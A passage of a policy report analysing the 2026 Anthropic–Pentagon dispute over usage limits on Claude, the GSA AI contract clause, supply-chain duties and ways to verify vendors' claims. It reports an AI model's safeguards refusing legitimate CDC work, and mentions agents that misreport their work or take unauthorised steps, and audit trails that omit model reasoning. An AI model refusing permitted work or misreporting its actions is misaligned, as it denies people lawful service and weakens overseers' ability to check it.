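Altman expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." This is a rival's guess and poor evidence of what xAI signed. But any supplier that insists on limits does face pressure, because the Department can give the work to a company that asks for none.

### From autumn 2025 to the ultimatum

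In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, debated the issue by email and exchanged draft wording. The district court treated these facts as undisputed.

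Amodei's reasons were partly technical. Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". On 15 January he sent Michael a detailed set of proposed guardrails and explained that they were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic also held that giving up the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose, so better test results alone might not have ended the disagreement.

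The two sides still dispute what Anthropic said at a meeting on 4 December. Michael later told the court that the company's leaders had said the Department should call Anthropic in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the discussion involved a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States, which Claude might help to stop, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. By late February the two sides were giving "starkly different accounts" of the conversation, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

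According to poweredbyai.app, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that no employee had told the Department that the company wanted an approval role in military operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. It noted that Michael's complaint about an "approval role" was based on Anthropic's offer to permit exceptions.

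Both sides may be describing the same offer to grant exceptions on request, which a supplier sees as a concession and an officer under attack sees as having to ask a company for permission. The parties could have avoided the problem by writing an exception for missile defence into the contract, and Amodei seems to have wanted to treat defensive weapons differently. Michael rejected the idea in an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026): "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." He called the proposed guardrails "just not workable".

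Hegseth's January memorandum made "any lawful use" the rule for all the Department's AI contracts, which left Michael less room to compromise. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that a company could not sell AI to the Department and then not let it do "Department of War things".

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and contractors from working with it, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president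 direct private companies to supply what national defence requires.

Amodei replied in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access requested. Anthropic offered to help the Department move to another supplier without disrupting its operations. At 3.47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation shortly afterwards, and Anthropic sued.

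### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic imposed its two limits through both contract terms and safeguards built into Claude. The court found that only the contract imposed them in Claude Gov, which the Department used. General safety training could still make Claude Gov decline some requests, but this would fall far short of enforcing the policy as written.

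When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, it met refusals that were unrelated to either limit. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but Anthropic's commercial safeguards are especially strict on biology. The most likely explanation is that safeguards meant for the general public blocked legitimate work.

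Government lawyers repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. The district court found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. The episode is weak evidence of bad faith, but it shows that an agency may need its supplier's help when a product will not do part of the agency's lawful work. The amount of help needed depends on what causes the refusal. A supplier can switch off an external filter for one customer, but to remove a trained-in refusal it has to train the model further or supply a different one.

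In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". Officials would find this hard to apply because a refusal does not reliably reveal its cause. The model may have learned to avoid a subject because of company policy, a legal requirement, or poor answers from earlier versions. Testers could find what triggers a refusal by sending pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, but they would still have to ask the developer why it trained the model that way. Some developers would probably respond to the clause by selling agencies a separate model, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov.

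Training would be a crude way to enforce Anthropic's two limits. Nothing in a list of coordinates shows a model whether an officer will review its ranking or a weapon will act on it. Two lists of addresses to be matched may not show whether the people are Americans, or whether the agency is doing the same for the whole country. A contract can state these conditions exactly, though the supplier may never find out if the customer breaks them. Trained-in refusals take effect immediately, so a military customer has more reason to fear them than contract terms. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a use that "any lawful use" permits, and the published clauses do not settle it.

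In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Department's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute from the one in the California case, and it gave great weight to the limits trained into the company's model. The majority held that a supplier that trains restrictions into its model can be "manipulat[ing]" the product, whatever its motive (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing authorised national-security work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Every major developer trains its models to decline some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors.

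### The government's case

The argument against letting a supplier restrict lawful uses runs roughly as follows:

1. Elected leaders, and the commanders they direct, answer to the public for the use of force.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes over part of that decision, and voters cannot remove its executives.
3. Commanders who are unsure whether a tool will do a lawful task, or whether they may use it, lose time and sometimes lives.
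4. So a supplier may choose whether to sell to the military, but not what the military lawfully does with the product.

Few people would dispute that elected leaders should answer for the use of force. A supplier's prohibition takes over part of their decision only if the government can't get the service elsewhere. In February 2026 it could not easily do so, because Claude was the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems. Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access might mean (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Eight companies now have agreements for classified work, so one supplier's refusal is much less like a veto. Even in February it was doubtful that a refusal amounted to a veto, since Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government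 powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

The argument about uncertainty is stronger, and it still holds when other suppliers enter the market, because a commander cannot change models in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court gave this "operational uncertainty" too little weight.

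One incident illustrates the Department's concern. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael took the comment as questioning whether that use was proper. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use. Even so, a commander could reasonably dislike learning that a supplier was asking about how its model was used.

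But some restrictions create much more uncertainty than others. If a contract plainly excludes a use, planners know before the operation that they need another tool. They face real uncertainty when the contract uses vague words like "mass" and "autonomous", or when the supplier decides on exceptions as they arise. The argument is therefore a good one against the telephone call that Michael described, but weaker against a short list of well-defined exclusions.

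### The supplier's case

Anthropic's side of the argument also has premises that can be true or false separately:

1. The developer knows better than the customer where its model is unreliable.
2. Some harmful uses are lawful only because they were impractical when legislators wrote the law.
3. Nobody has to sell to the government, and a company that may refuse a whole contract may also offer to supply only part of what the government wants.
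4. So a supplier may exclude uses that it believes are unsafe or that the law has not caught up with.

WBUR (2026) broadcast Amodei's claim that current AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons because of a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. Developers know this problem unusually well because they see a model fail through many rounds of training and testing, but the Department knows more about the battlefield and runs its own tests. Claims about reliability also go out of date, so a limit based on them, unlike one based on the company's values, should come with a test that would lift the limit if a model passed.

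Concerns about reliability give less support to the limit on surveillance, because a model that made no mistakes would be better at watching a whole population, and most people who object to mass surveillance would object more to such a model. Anthropic therefore has to rely mainly on the claim that the law is out of date. That may well be true, but it does not by itself show that a company should decide what the law ought to have been.

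A company's freedom not to sell is the least controversial premise. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department replace it. A supplier can still do harm by leaving when the customer depends on it, so the case for this freedom is stronger before a contract begins, or with a handover period, than in the middle of a war. Refusing to sell also protects the public only while other suppliers refuse too. If a rival accepts "any lawful use", the government can use that rival's model for the surveillance Anthropic refused to support.

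Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because terms negotiated with one supplier bind nobody else.

### Buying data on a whole population

Suppose an agency buys location records, browsing histories and lists of social contacts from commercial brokers, and has a model combine them into a file on every American. In an interview posted by Versolexis, Amodei described a similar case in which the government buys data collected by private firms and analyses it in bulk with AI. "That isn't illegal," he said; "it was just never useful before the era of AI."

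A rough calculation supports him. If an analyst needed an hour to compile each file, 340 million files would take 340 million hours, or a year's work for 170,000 analysts. No agency could have spared that many analysts, so the labour required protected people in a way the law did not, and a model removes most of that labour.

"Any lawful use" would permit a project to compile a file on every American from purchased records, as long as the purchases were legal. OpenAI's original clause might also have permitted it, if purchased records did not count as private information. The March amendment probably forbids it, because such a project would be intentional. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance also forbids it, on any ordinary reading.

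The government's argument is weakest when a model would be used to profile a population. Voters can hold officials responsible only for what they know about, and an agency has strong reasons to keep such a system secret from the voters it watches. Nobody needs to decide within seconds whether to profile a population, so the delay caused by a restriction would rarely lead to deaths. The government could reply that bulk data helps to find spies and terrorists. That would justify supervised searches about particular suspects, which a well-drafted clause could allow.

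There is a strong case that the law is out of date. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying several kinds of personal data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. Some will conclude that suppliers are right to fill this gap in the law for now, while others will say that a company should not use its terms of sale to revive a proposal that failed to become law. The first view seems better to us as long as the supplier only withholds its own product, because the agency remains free to do lawful work by other means.

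### A weapon that loses its link

An armed drone may lose its radio link to jamming while flying towards an area that a human operator has chosen. Its designers could program it to turn back, to continue to a target the operator has already picked, or to find and attack a new target by itself. The dispute over autonomous weapons arises only with the third option.

Yudilevich quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, as saying that the US military has used autonomous weapon systems for more than 40 years. Ship-defence guns that fire on incoming missiles are an example. The Department thoroughly tested the older technology in these systems for narrow tasks, whereas a general-purpose model might have to tell a soldier from a farmer in a place that none of its testers had imagined. Amodei's objection does not cover the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and he accepts that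 democracies may at some point need fully autonomous ones.

Anthropic's policy would forbid the drone from using Claude to choose a new target. "Any lawful use" and the wording of OpenAI's contract would both permit it once the weapon had passed the Department's reviews. But OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, which a drone without a link cannot reach. That restriction gives real protection in this case, but would do less to stop a weapon that stayed connected.

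The government has a better claim to decide whether a drone may continue its mission after losing contact than it has to decide how purchased data may be used. A named commander launches the drone, sets the area and time limit, and can answer for the result. Jamming is common in modern war, and a drone that stops whenever it loses contact may leave the soldiers who depend on it exposed. Nobody can arrange an exception after the link is lost, so the government and the firm have to agree on the rule before launch.

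The supplier's knowledge matters most here too, because no operator is there to correct a mistake. The disagreement is about performance, so evidence could largely settle it. The parties could agree on a test under realistic jamming, with a maximum rate of wrongful attacks, and exclude the use until the model passed. The directive already requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions. But because the directive is the Department's own policy, a later Secretary could relax it without asking Congress, so a supplier that wanted the test to last would need it written into the contract.

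## Contract terms for disclosure, testing, change and suspension

A government contract can set out what an agency may do with a model. It can also require the supplier to disclose how the product works, allow tests, warn of changes, report security failures and return the agency's data when the contract ends. The most detailed public example is clause 552.239-7001 of the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA published drafts on 6 March and 17 June 2026, issued the final text on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October.

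Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026) traces the clause to M-25-22, a memorandum in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. The final version applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it (Mondaq, 2026). It does not cover a contractor that only uses a chatbot for its own administrative work. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that officials can use before formal rulemaking. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

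### What each term gives the agency

A commercial purchase usually brings in the seller's terms, so the contract needs a rule for conflicts between the two sides' documents. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) approved GSA's current general terms for commercial purchases. Among the parts of a contract, those terms rank the schedule of what the government is buying first and the seller's standard agreement third. GSA's March draft placed the AI clause in the top rank. The final clause still overrides conflicting company policies and click-through terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

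The precedence rule matters only where two documents conflict, so its effect depends heavily on the scope of the licence, which GSA changed. If the clause gives the government a licence for every lawful purpose, it overrides most of a developer's usage policy. If the licence covers only the work described in the contract, a developer's ban on an unrelated use can probably stand, because nothing in the clause contradicts it.

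The general terms also bar a supplier from suspending or revoking the government's rights when it believes an agency has broken the supplier's rules, unless the contract allows it. The supplier must bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act and keep providing the service in the meantime. After the award, it cannot tighten its usage policy in a way that limits the government's rights unless the government signs the change. It can still change the policy for other customers at short notice.

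GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of a proposed contract clause, gave a contractor 30 days after winning the contract to name every AI system it used in the work. The June draft allowed 120 days from the start of work unless the contract set another date, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The March draft also let an agency request documents such as system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and test results, but only "existing commercial documentation". The June draft also exempted trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency therefore gets only documents that already exist, and the developer decides how much detail to include in them.

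The audit trail covers what a system did with a particular request. When a product reasons in steps, searches documents or acts as an agent, the final clause requires it to provide a summary of the steps it records, both on screen (if it has a user interface) and through a programming interface. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* pointed out that this summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. An auditor could see that a benefits tool opened three files and ignored a fourth, but might not learn why. The supplier also largely decides which steps the product records. The March draft was stricter, requiring a reason for each decision to route a request to one model rather than another, and direct links to every source used.

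The right to test is perhaps the strongest term in the clause. It lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". In the March draft, the tests applied to the product as configured for government users, and the contractor had to supply the tools for running them. The government could keep its questions secret, so the supplier couldn't tune the product to pass them. But testing a finished product reveals little about how the developer trained it.

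The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists separate deadlines for different model changes. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces a model. If the developer retires a model, the contractor must pass the news on within five business days of the developer's notice and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. If a change materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less truthful, the contractor has seven days to report it, so officials may use the worse version for a week before they hear about it. The March draft gave agencies no right to keep the old version. It required contractors only to make a "reasonable effort" to let an agency try a major new version alongside the old one for 30 days, or a minor one for 15.

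A contractor has 72 hours from discovery to report a security incident that affects the model and may endanger government data. It must then send daily updates until it resolves the problem, and keep the evidence for 90 days. The definition of an incident concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, so an agent that misreported its work or took an unauthorised step might not cause a reportable incident if the data stayed safe and intact. The contractor must separately report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it.

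The government may suspend its use of the model "at any time". Any customer can stop using a product, so the term's main value is that the agency does not have to prove it had grounds for suspension. In practice, an office that has built its daily work around one model will hesitate to switch it off.

The exit terms therefore matter long before a contract ends. A contractor must help the agency move its data in open or standard formats and must not set conditions that seriously hinder a move to another service. When the contract ends, it must delete the government's data and anything built from it, including search indexes, backups and the weights of any model further trained on that data. The agency leaves with its documents and records, but the developer keeps the underlying model, so the agency may have to rewrite and retest the instructions it had tuned to that model.

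The Department of Defense buys under its own terms. Its contract templates date from 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, and allow 15 business days, or about three weeks, for a reply to notices. If the same period applied to GSA's 30-day notice of a new model, it would leave about nine days between the reply deadline and the change.

### Why GSA rewrote the clause twice

The March draft appeared a week after the Department of Defense's deadline for Anthropic passed, and it contained much the same demand. GSA then dropped a large part of it.

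| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final clause, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence scope | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The work defined in the contract or order, using commercially available features | A licence to use the model; no change in scope reported |
| Refusals | Model must not refuse on the basis of company policy | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Foreign components | Prohibited | Ban removed; limits on control by foreign governments | Contractor must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
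| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to supply a neutral tool; diversity, equity and inclusion named as a dogma | Neutral tool still required; the named example removed | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Testing | Government may run its own automated tests at any time | No change reported | Right kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
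| Liability for the cost of removing the system | Contractor pays reasonable costs if it loses the contract for breaching the neutrality principles | Capped; notice and a chance to fix the problem first | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The licence drew much of the early criticism. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) argued that the March draft turned the Pentagon's demand on one supplier into a standard term for every AI vendor. GSA's June wording tied the licence to the work in the contract and to features that the firm sells commercially. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower grant (PSC, 2026). The change also suits commercial purchasing, since a firm that sells the same model to hospitals and banks has not set its price to cover every lawful government use.

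GSA also dropped its ban on refusals in June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), another Wiley alert. The March draft had said the ban did not require a firm to retrain its model or alter the weights, so a supplier could have left trained-in refusals in place. The government therefore probably lost less by dropping the ban than the ban's wording suggested.

The draft's foreign-component rule was its least practical part. It prohibited any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", which could rule out an American model because of one software library written abroad. In June, GSA replaced this with limits on foreign governments' control. The software trade association BSA still asked GSA to remove the foreign restrictions on open-source components. The final clause does not require contractors to pass the rules on foreign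 origin and control down to open-source components, or to "fully open" models whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models released with weights alone are not exempt. GSA seems to have based the exemption on what a buyer can inspect, since an outsider cannot easily tell from weights what a foreign developer trained into them.

GSA had less freedom over political neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, and on 11 December OMB followed it with memorandum M-26-04. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas", according to the text quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI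 tools* (2025). The memorandum covers both existing and new contracts. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explained that agencies must require vendors to provide enough information to judge whether a product complies. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), and GSA published its first draft five days before the deadline.

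A tester can partly measure truthfulness by comparing answers with known facts, but neutrality is much harder to measure because people who disagree about a policy also tend to disagree about what a neutral account of it would contain. Contractors also complained that most of them do not train the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, told GSA that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected, fearing that officials would use the principles to press their own politics on suppliers.

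Both complaints had an effect. The final clause requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Tillipman, interviewed in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the old requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". GSA also deleted the list of principles from the clause, but the executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and a supplier that is equally unsure will struggle to prepare for a test of it.

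The government clearly gained on suspension. Both drafts let an agency suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, which implied that such problems had to exist. The final wording removes that condition. Because the test for ideological content is also vague, an official can stop using a model over its politics without showing that it did anything wrong. The cap on liability reduces the financial loss for a supplier that loses its contract for cause, but if the agency only suspends the model, the supplier may lose more in business than in removal costs.

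### Passing duties down the supply chain

The developer of an AI model often has not signed the government's contract and so is not bound by its terms. GSA tried three ways to make those terms apply to the developer.

In March, GSA's proposal made the contractor answer for every company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI system, even those that were not subcontractors. In June, it defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and set separate duties for each, which the contractor had to pass on. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that these duties would reach companies with no part in the main contract.

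Two suppliers with different roles objected to the June scheme. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform like its own responsible for every aspect of how a third party's model behaves. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected that the duties would fall on publishers that never receive government data. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A publisher of open-weight models may not know that an agency is using its model, in which case it could neither sign the terms nor comply with them.

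GSA largely adopted that principle in September. A contractor must now pass duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but only to the extent that they handle government data. It must also use its best efforts to vet them, and may rely on their written assurances and existing security certificates.

This rule makes sense for protecting data but works less well for the clause's other purposes, because a developer that never sees the data may still be the only party that knows why a new version of its model answers differently. Palantir's complaint deserves some sympathy, but it does not fully support the company's position. The agency has no contract with the developer either, so nobody would be responsible for the model if the contractor were not, and the contractor at least chose it.

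### A small company with a large supplier

Mondaq's article on the March draft describes a hypothetical company with 200 staff that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) through a GSA schedule. The tool sends each document to a large developer's model and displays the answer. The company uses the model under a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate.

Under the final clause the tool is covered, since the model is its main feature and VA documents go straight into it. The developer receives those documents, so the company has to treat it as a subcontractor and pass the data duties on. The work then divides roughly like this:

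| Duty | What the company can do itself | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name the model and describe its own settings | Reveal whether it modified the model to satisfy a foreign government |
| Audit trail | Record which files the tool opened and what it sent to the model | Expose any steps the model takes before it answers |
| Testing | Open the tool to the VA's test questions | Keep the tested version in service |
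| Notice of change | Give 30 days' notice before it switches models | Announce retirements, and any update that weakens safeguards |
| Incidents | Report a break-in on its own systems within 72 hours | Detect a break-in on its servers and report it promptly |
| Use of data | Train nothing on VA documents | Do the same, and keep its staff from reading them |
| Exit | Export the files and delete its own copies and indexes | Delete the prompts and answers it has stored |

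Some of the deadlines allow for this dependence. The company has a week after the developer announces a model's retirement to tell the VA. The 72-hour deadline for violations of the clause starts only when the company actually knows about them. Unannounced updates are harder to detect. If the developer adjusts the model and it begins to leave out part of a veteran's medical history, the company may notice only if it runs a fixed set of test documents every day and compares the results. This testing is inexpensive, and a careful firm would do it with or without a clause.

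A contractor can't solve the problem of training data just by being careful. Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026) warned that most commercial AI platforms' standard terms do not rule out training on customers' data, and that some claim the right to do it. GSA's clause forbids such training unless the contract expressly allows it. A company with 200 staff can't make a large developer rewrite its agreement, and the company's promise to the VA does not bind the developer. If the developer suspends the company's account, the VA loses the service too. The general rule that a supplier must keep performing during a dispute protects the agency against the company, but it does not bind the developer, whose click-through agreement with the company is a private contract.

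The company could move to a version of the model that the developer or a cloud platform sells on terms written for government work, probably at a higher price. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that no developer handles the data, and pay to operate it. Or it could stop selling to the government. Refusing the clause while keeping the schedule contract is risky, because GSA can decline to extend the contracts of firms that do not accept. GSA's plan in the spring would have given existing contractors 60 days to do so.

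If the company accepts the terms and then breaches them, it could owe large sums for its size. On a $400,000 order, the cap on removal costs would be $100,000, but the cap does not cover fraud claims. OMB has called compliance with its requirements "material to contract eligibility and payment", so a company that knowingly billed the VA while breaking them could face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

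The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control." The example supports this argument for incidents on the developer's servers, but less so for the choice of supplier, which the company controls. GSA could do more than either firm by negotiating terms with the few large developers and letting small contractors buy under them, because it has the bargaining power that a 200-person company lacks.

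### Contracts in place of legislation

Tillipman criticized "regulation by contract" for military AI, but much of that criticism also applies to GSA's clause. The clause binds only firms that sell through GSA, and some companies have warned that they may look for government work elsewhere. The March draft also let the parties to each order renegotiate the paragraphs on intellectual property, privacy, data formats and notice of change, so two agencies with the same product might not have had the same rights.

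GSA's clause is public, whereas most of the Department of Defense's agreement with OpenAI remains unpublished, so secrecy is a smaller problem here. Under GSA's general terms, a supplier's agreement does not count as confidential. But the public might never learn whether a supplier had followed the clause. In the March draft, the government had no duty to disclose its tests and promised not to release a contractor's confidential documents unless the law required it.

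The more basic weakness is that the clause gives every right to the buyer, who may not want to use it. An agency has little reason to look for faults in a product it likes. The clause also leaves officials wide discretion to act against a supplier they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the mild final wording on accuracy could help an official "force the hand of a vendor", although he considers it much better than the earlier version. GSA wrote the clause without a new vote in Congress and could withdraw it the same way. Palantir denied that GSA had authority to issue a government-wide rule at all.

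The reply is that contracts take effect sooner. GSA's clause took effect 227 days after its first draft, including two rounds of public comment that changed it a great deal. The European Commission is pursuing one of the same aims, protection from foreign control, through legislation. According to Inside Government Contracts, its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud providers that sell to public bodies. Such a law would bind public buyers whether or not they cared about the issue, and no single agency could waive it. But the act is still a proposal, while American contractors already work under GSA's terms.

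Speed also lets a purchasing agency correct its mistakes. GSA dropped the ban on foreign components 103 days after proposing it. If Congress had enacted the March draft, contractors might have had to comply with the ban for years.

This argument is strong for the terms that protect the government as a customer. An agency needs notice of changes, control of its data and a way out of the contract now, and it has strong reason to enforce those terms. The argument is much weaker when the people at risk are outside the contract. If an update makes the document tool less reliable, the seven-day notice goes to the VA's contracting officer, and the veterans whose files the tool processes have no right to see that notice.

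## Checking what the supplier says about its model

GSA's clause lets an agency ask for documents and run tests, but officials still have to work out whether the supplier's answers are true. A disclosure is the supplier's own statement, for example that its model answers 90 percent of questions correctly. Assurance is a reason someone offers for trusting that statement, such as a warranty, a certificate or an auditor's opinion. Verification is a check that does not depend on the supplier's word. An agency could verify the 90 percent figure by putting a thousand of its own questions to the model and counting the wrong answers.

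An agency can collect many disclosures and certificates without verifying anything. A security certificate may show that a firm controls who can log in to its systems, but it does not show how often its model misreads a document.

| Method | Claims it can settle | Access the checker needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the supplier has put in writing, including what the product is for | The documents | The supplier leaves out awkward facts, and nobody checks the rest |
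| Tests from outside | Whether the model can do a task, and how often it fails on the test prompts | Permission to send prompts, sometimes with safeguards off | The prompts differ from real use, or there are too few of them |
| Audit with privileged access | How the developer trained and tested the model, or what happened in an incident | Internal records, staff and the models themselves | The developer limits the scope, time or tools |
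| Attestation | Which model or program is running on a machine | Suitable chips and a fingerprint of the tested model | Someone breaks the hardware, or the proof omits settings that matter |

Attestation can give the strongest proof of the four, but only about which model is running. An agency would still need to test whether that model is any good.

### What vendors disclose when governments ask

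The GovAI Coalition, which more than 600 American public bodies have joined, offers agencies a form called the AI FactSheet to send to vendors. It has 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and bias. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined whether vendors' answers help officials judge a product. They analysed the 39 FactSheets completed by October 2025, spent about 20 hours interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and took part in the coalition's meetings for months.

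Two researchers independently scored the answers using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant minimal disclosure, 2 partial and 3 substantive. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true, so a detailed but false answer could have scored 3. The team also grouped recurring patterns in the wording of the answers.

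Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 scoring 3. On training data, 22 scored 1 and 10 scored 2. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Even the better answers had gaps. The maker of a tool for reviewing building permits said it had trained the tool on old project files from municipalities but did not name the municipalities.

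Vendors' reporting on performance was no better. Twenty-one vendors reported no results, though 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave an overall figure, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the data behind it. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so an official could not have compared two products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with sales claims, including a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

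The interviews suggest three reasons. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated the form as advertising. They also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain anything more revealing. Many had built their products on another company's model, so they did not know what data had gone into it. A legal duty to answer might overcome the first two problems, but it would not give vendors information that the model's developer withholds.

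Officials could use the FactSheets to decide whether a product suited their needs, but rarely to assess its quality. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, and leaves each government to interpret the answers. Many agencies rely instead on security certificates, but there is no established equivalent for a model's behaviour or bias. Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works better as the start of a conversation with the vendor. When a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. One city privacy specialist said a vendor had answered openly because it "felt safe in the relationship".

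That is a real benefit, though the extra information a vendor shares out of trust is no easier to check. The researchers advise local governments not to base technical evaluation on FactSheets and to add audits, pilots and tests. They also suggest that governments share their experience of products they have bought. The researchers interviewed only vendors with 200 or fewer staff. Large developers publish much longer documents, so the scores may not apply to them, though they have the same reasons to leave out bad news.

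### Government laboratories and their legal footing

Few city governments could test whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack. Two national bodies do this work, and both depend on developers' cooperation.

The American testing body began 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it signed more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements let the government test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need such versions because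 they learn little about whether a model could write an attack when it refuses to try.

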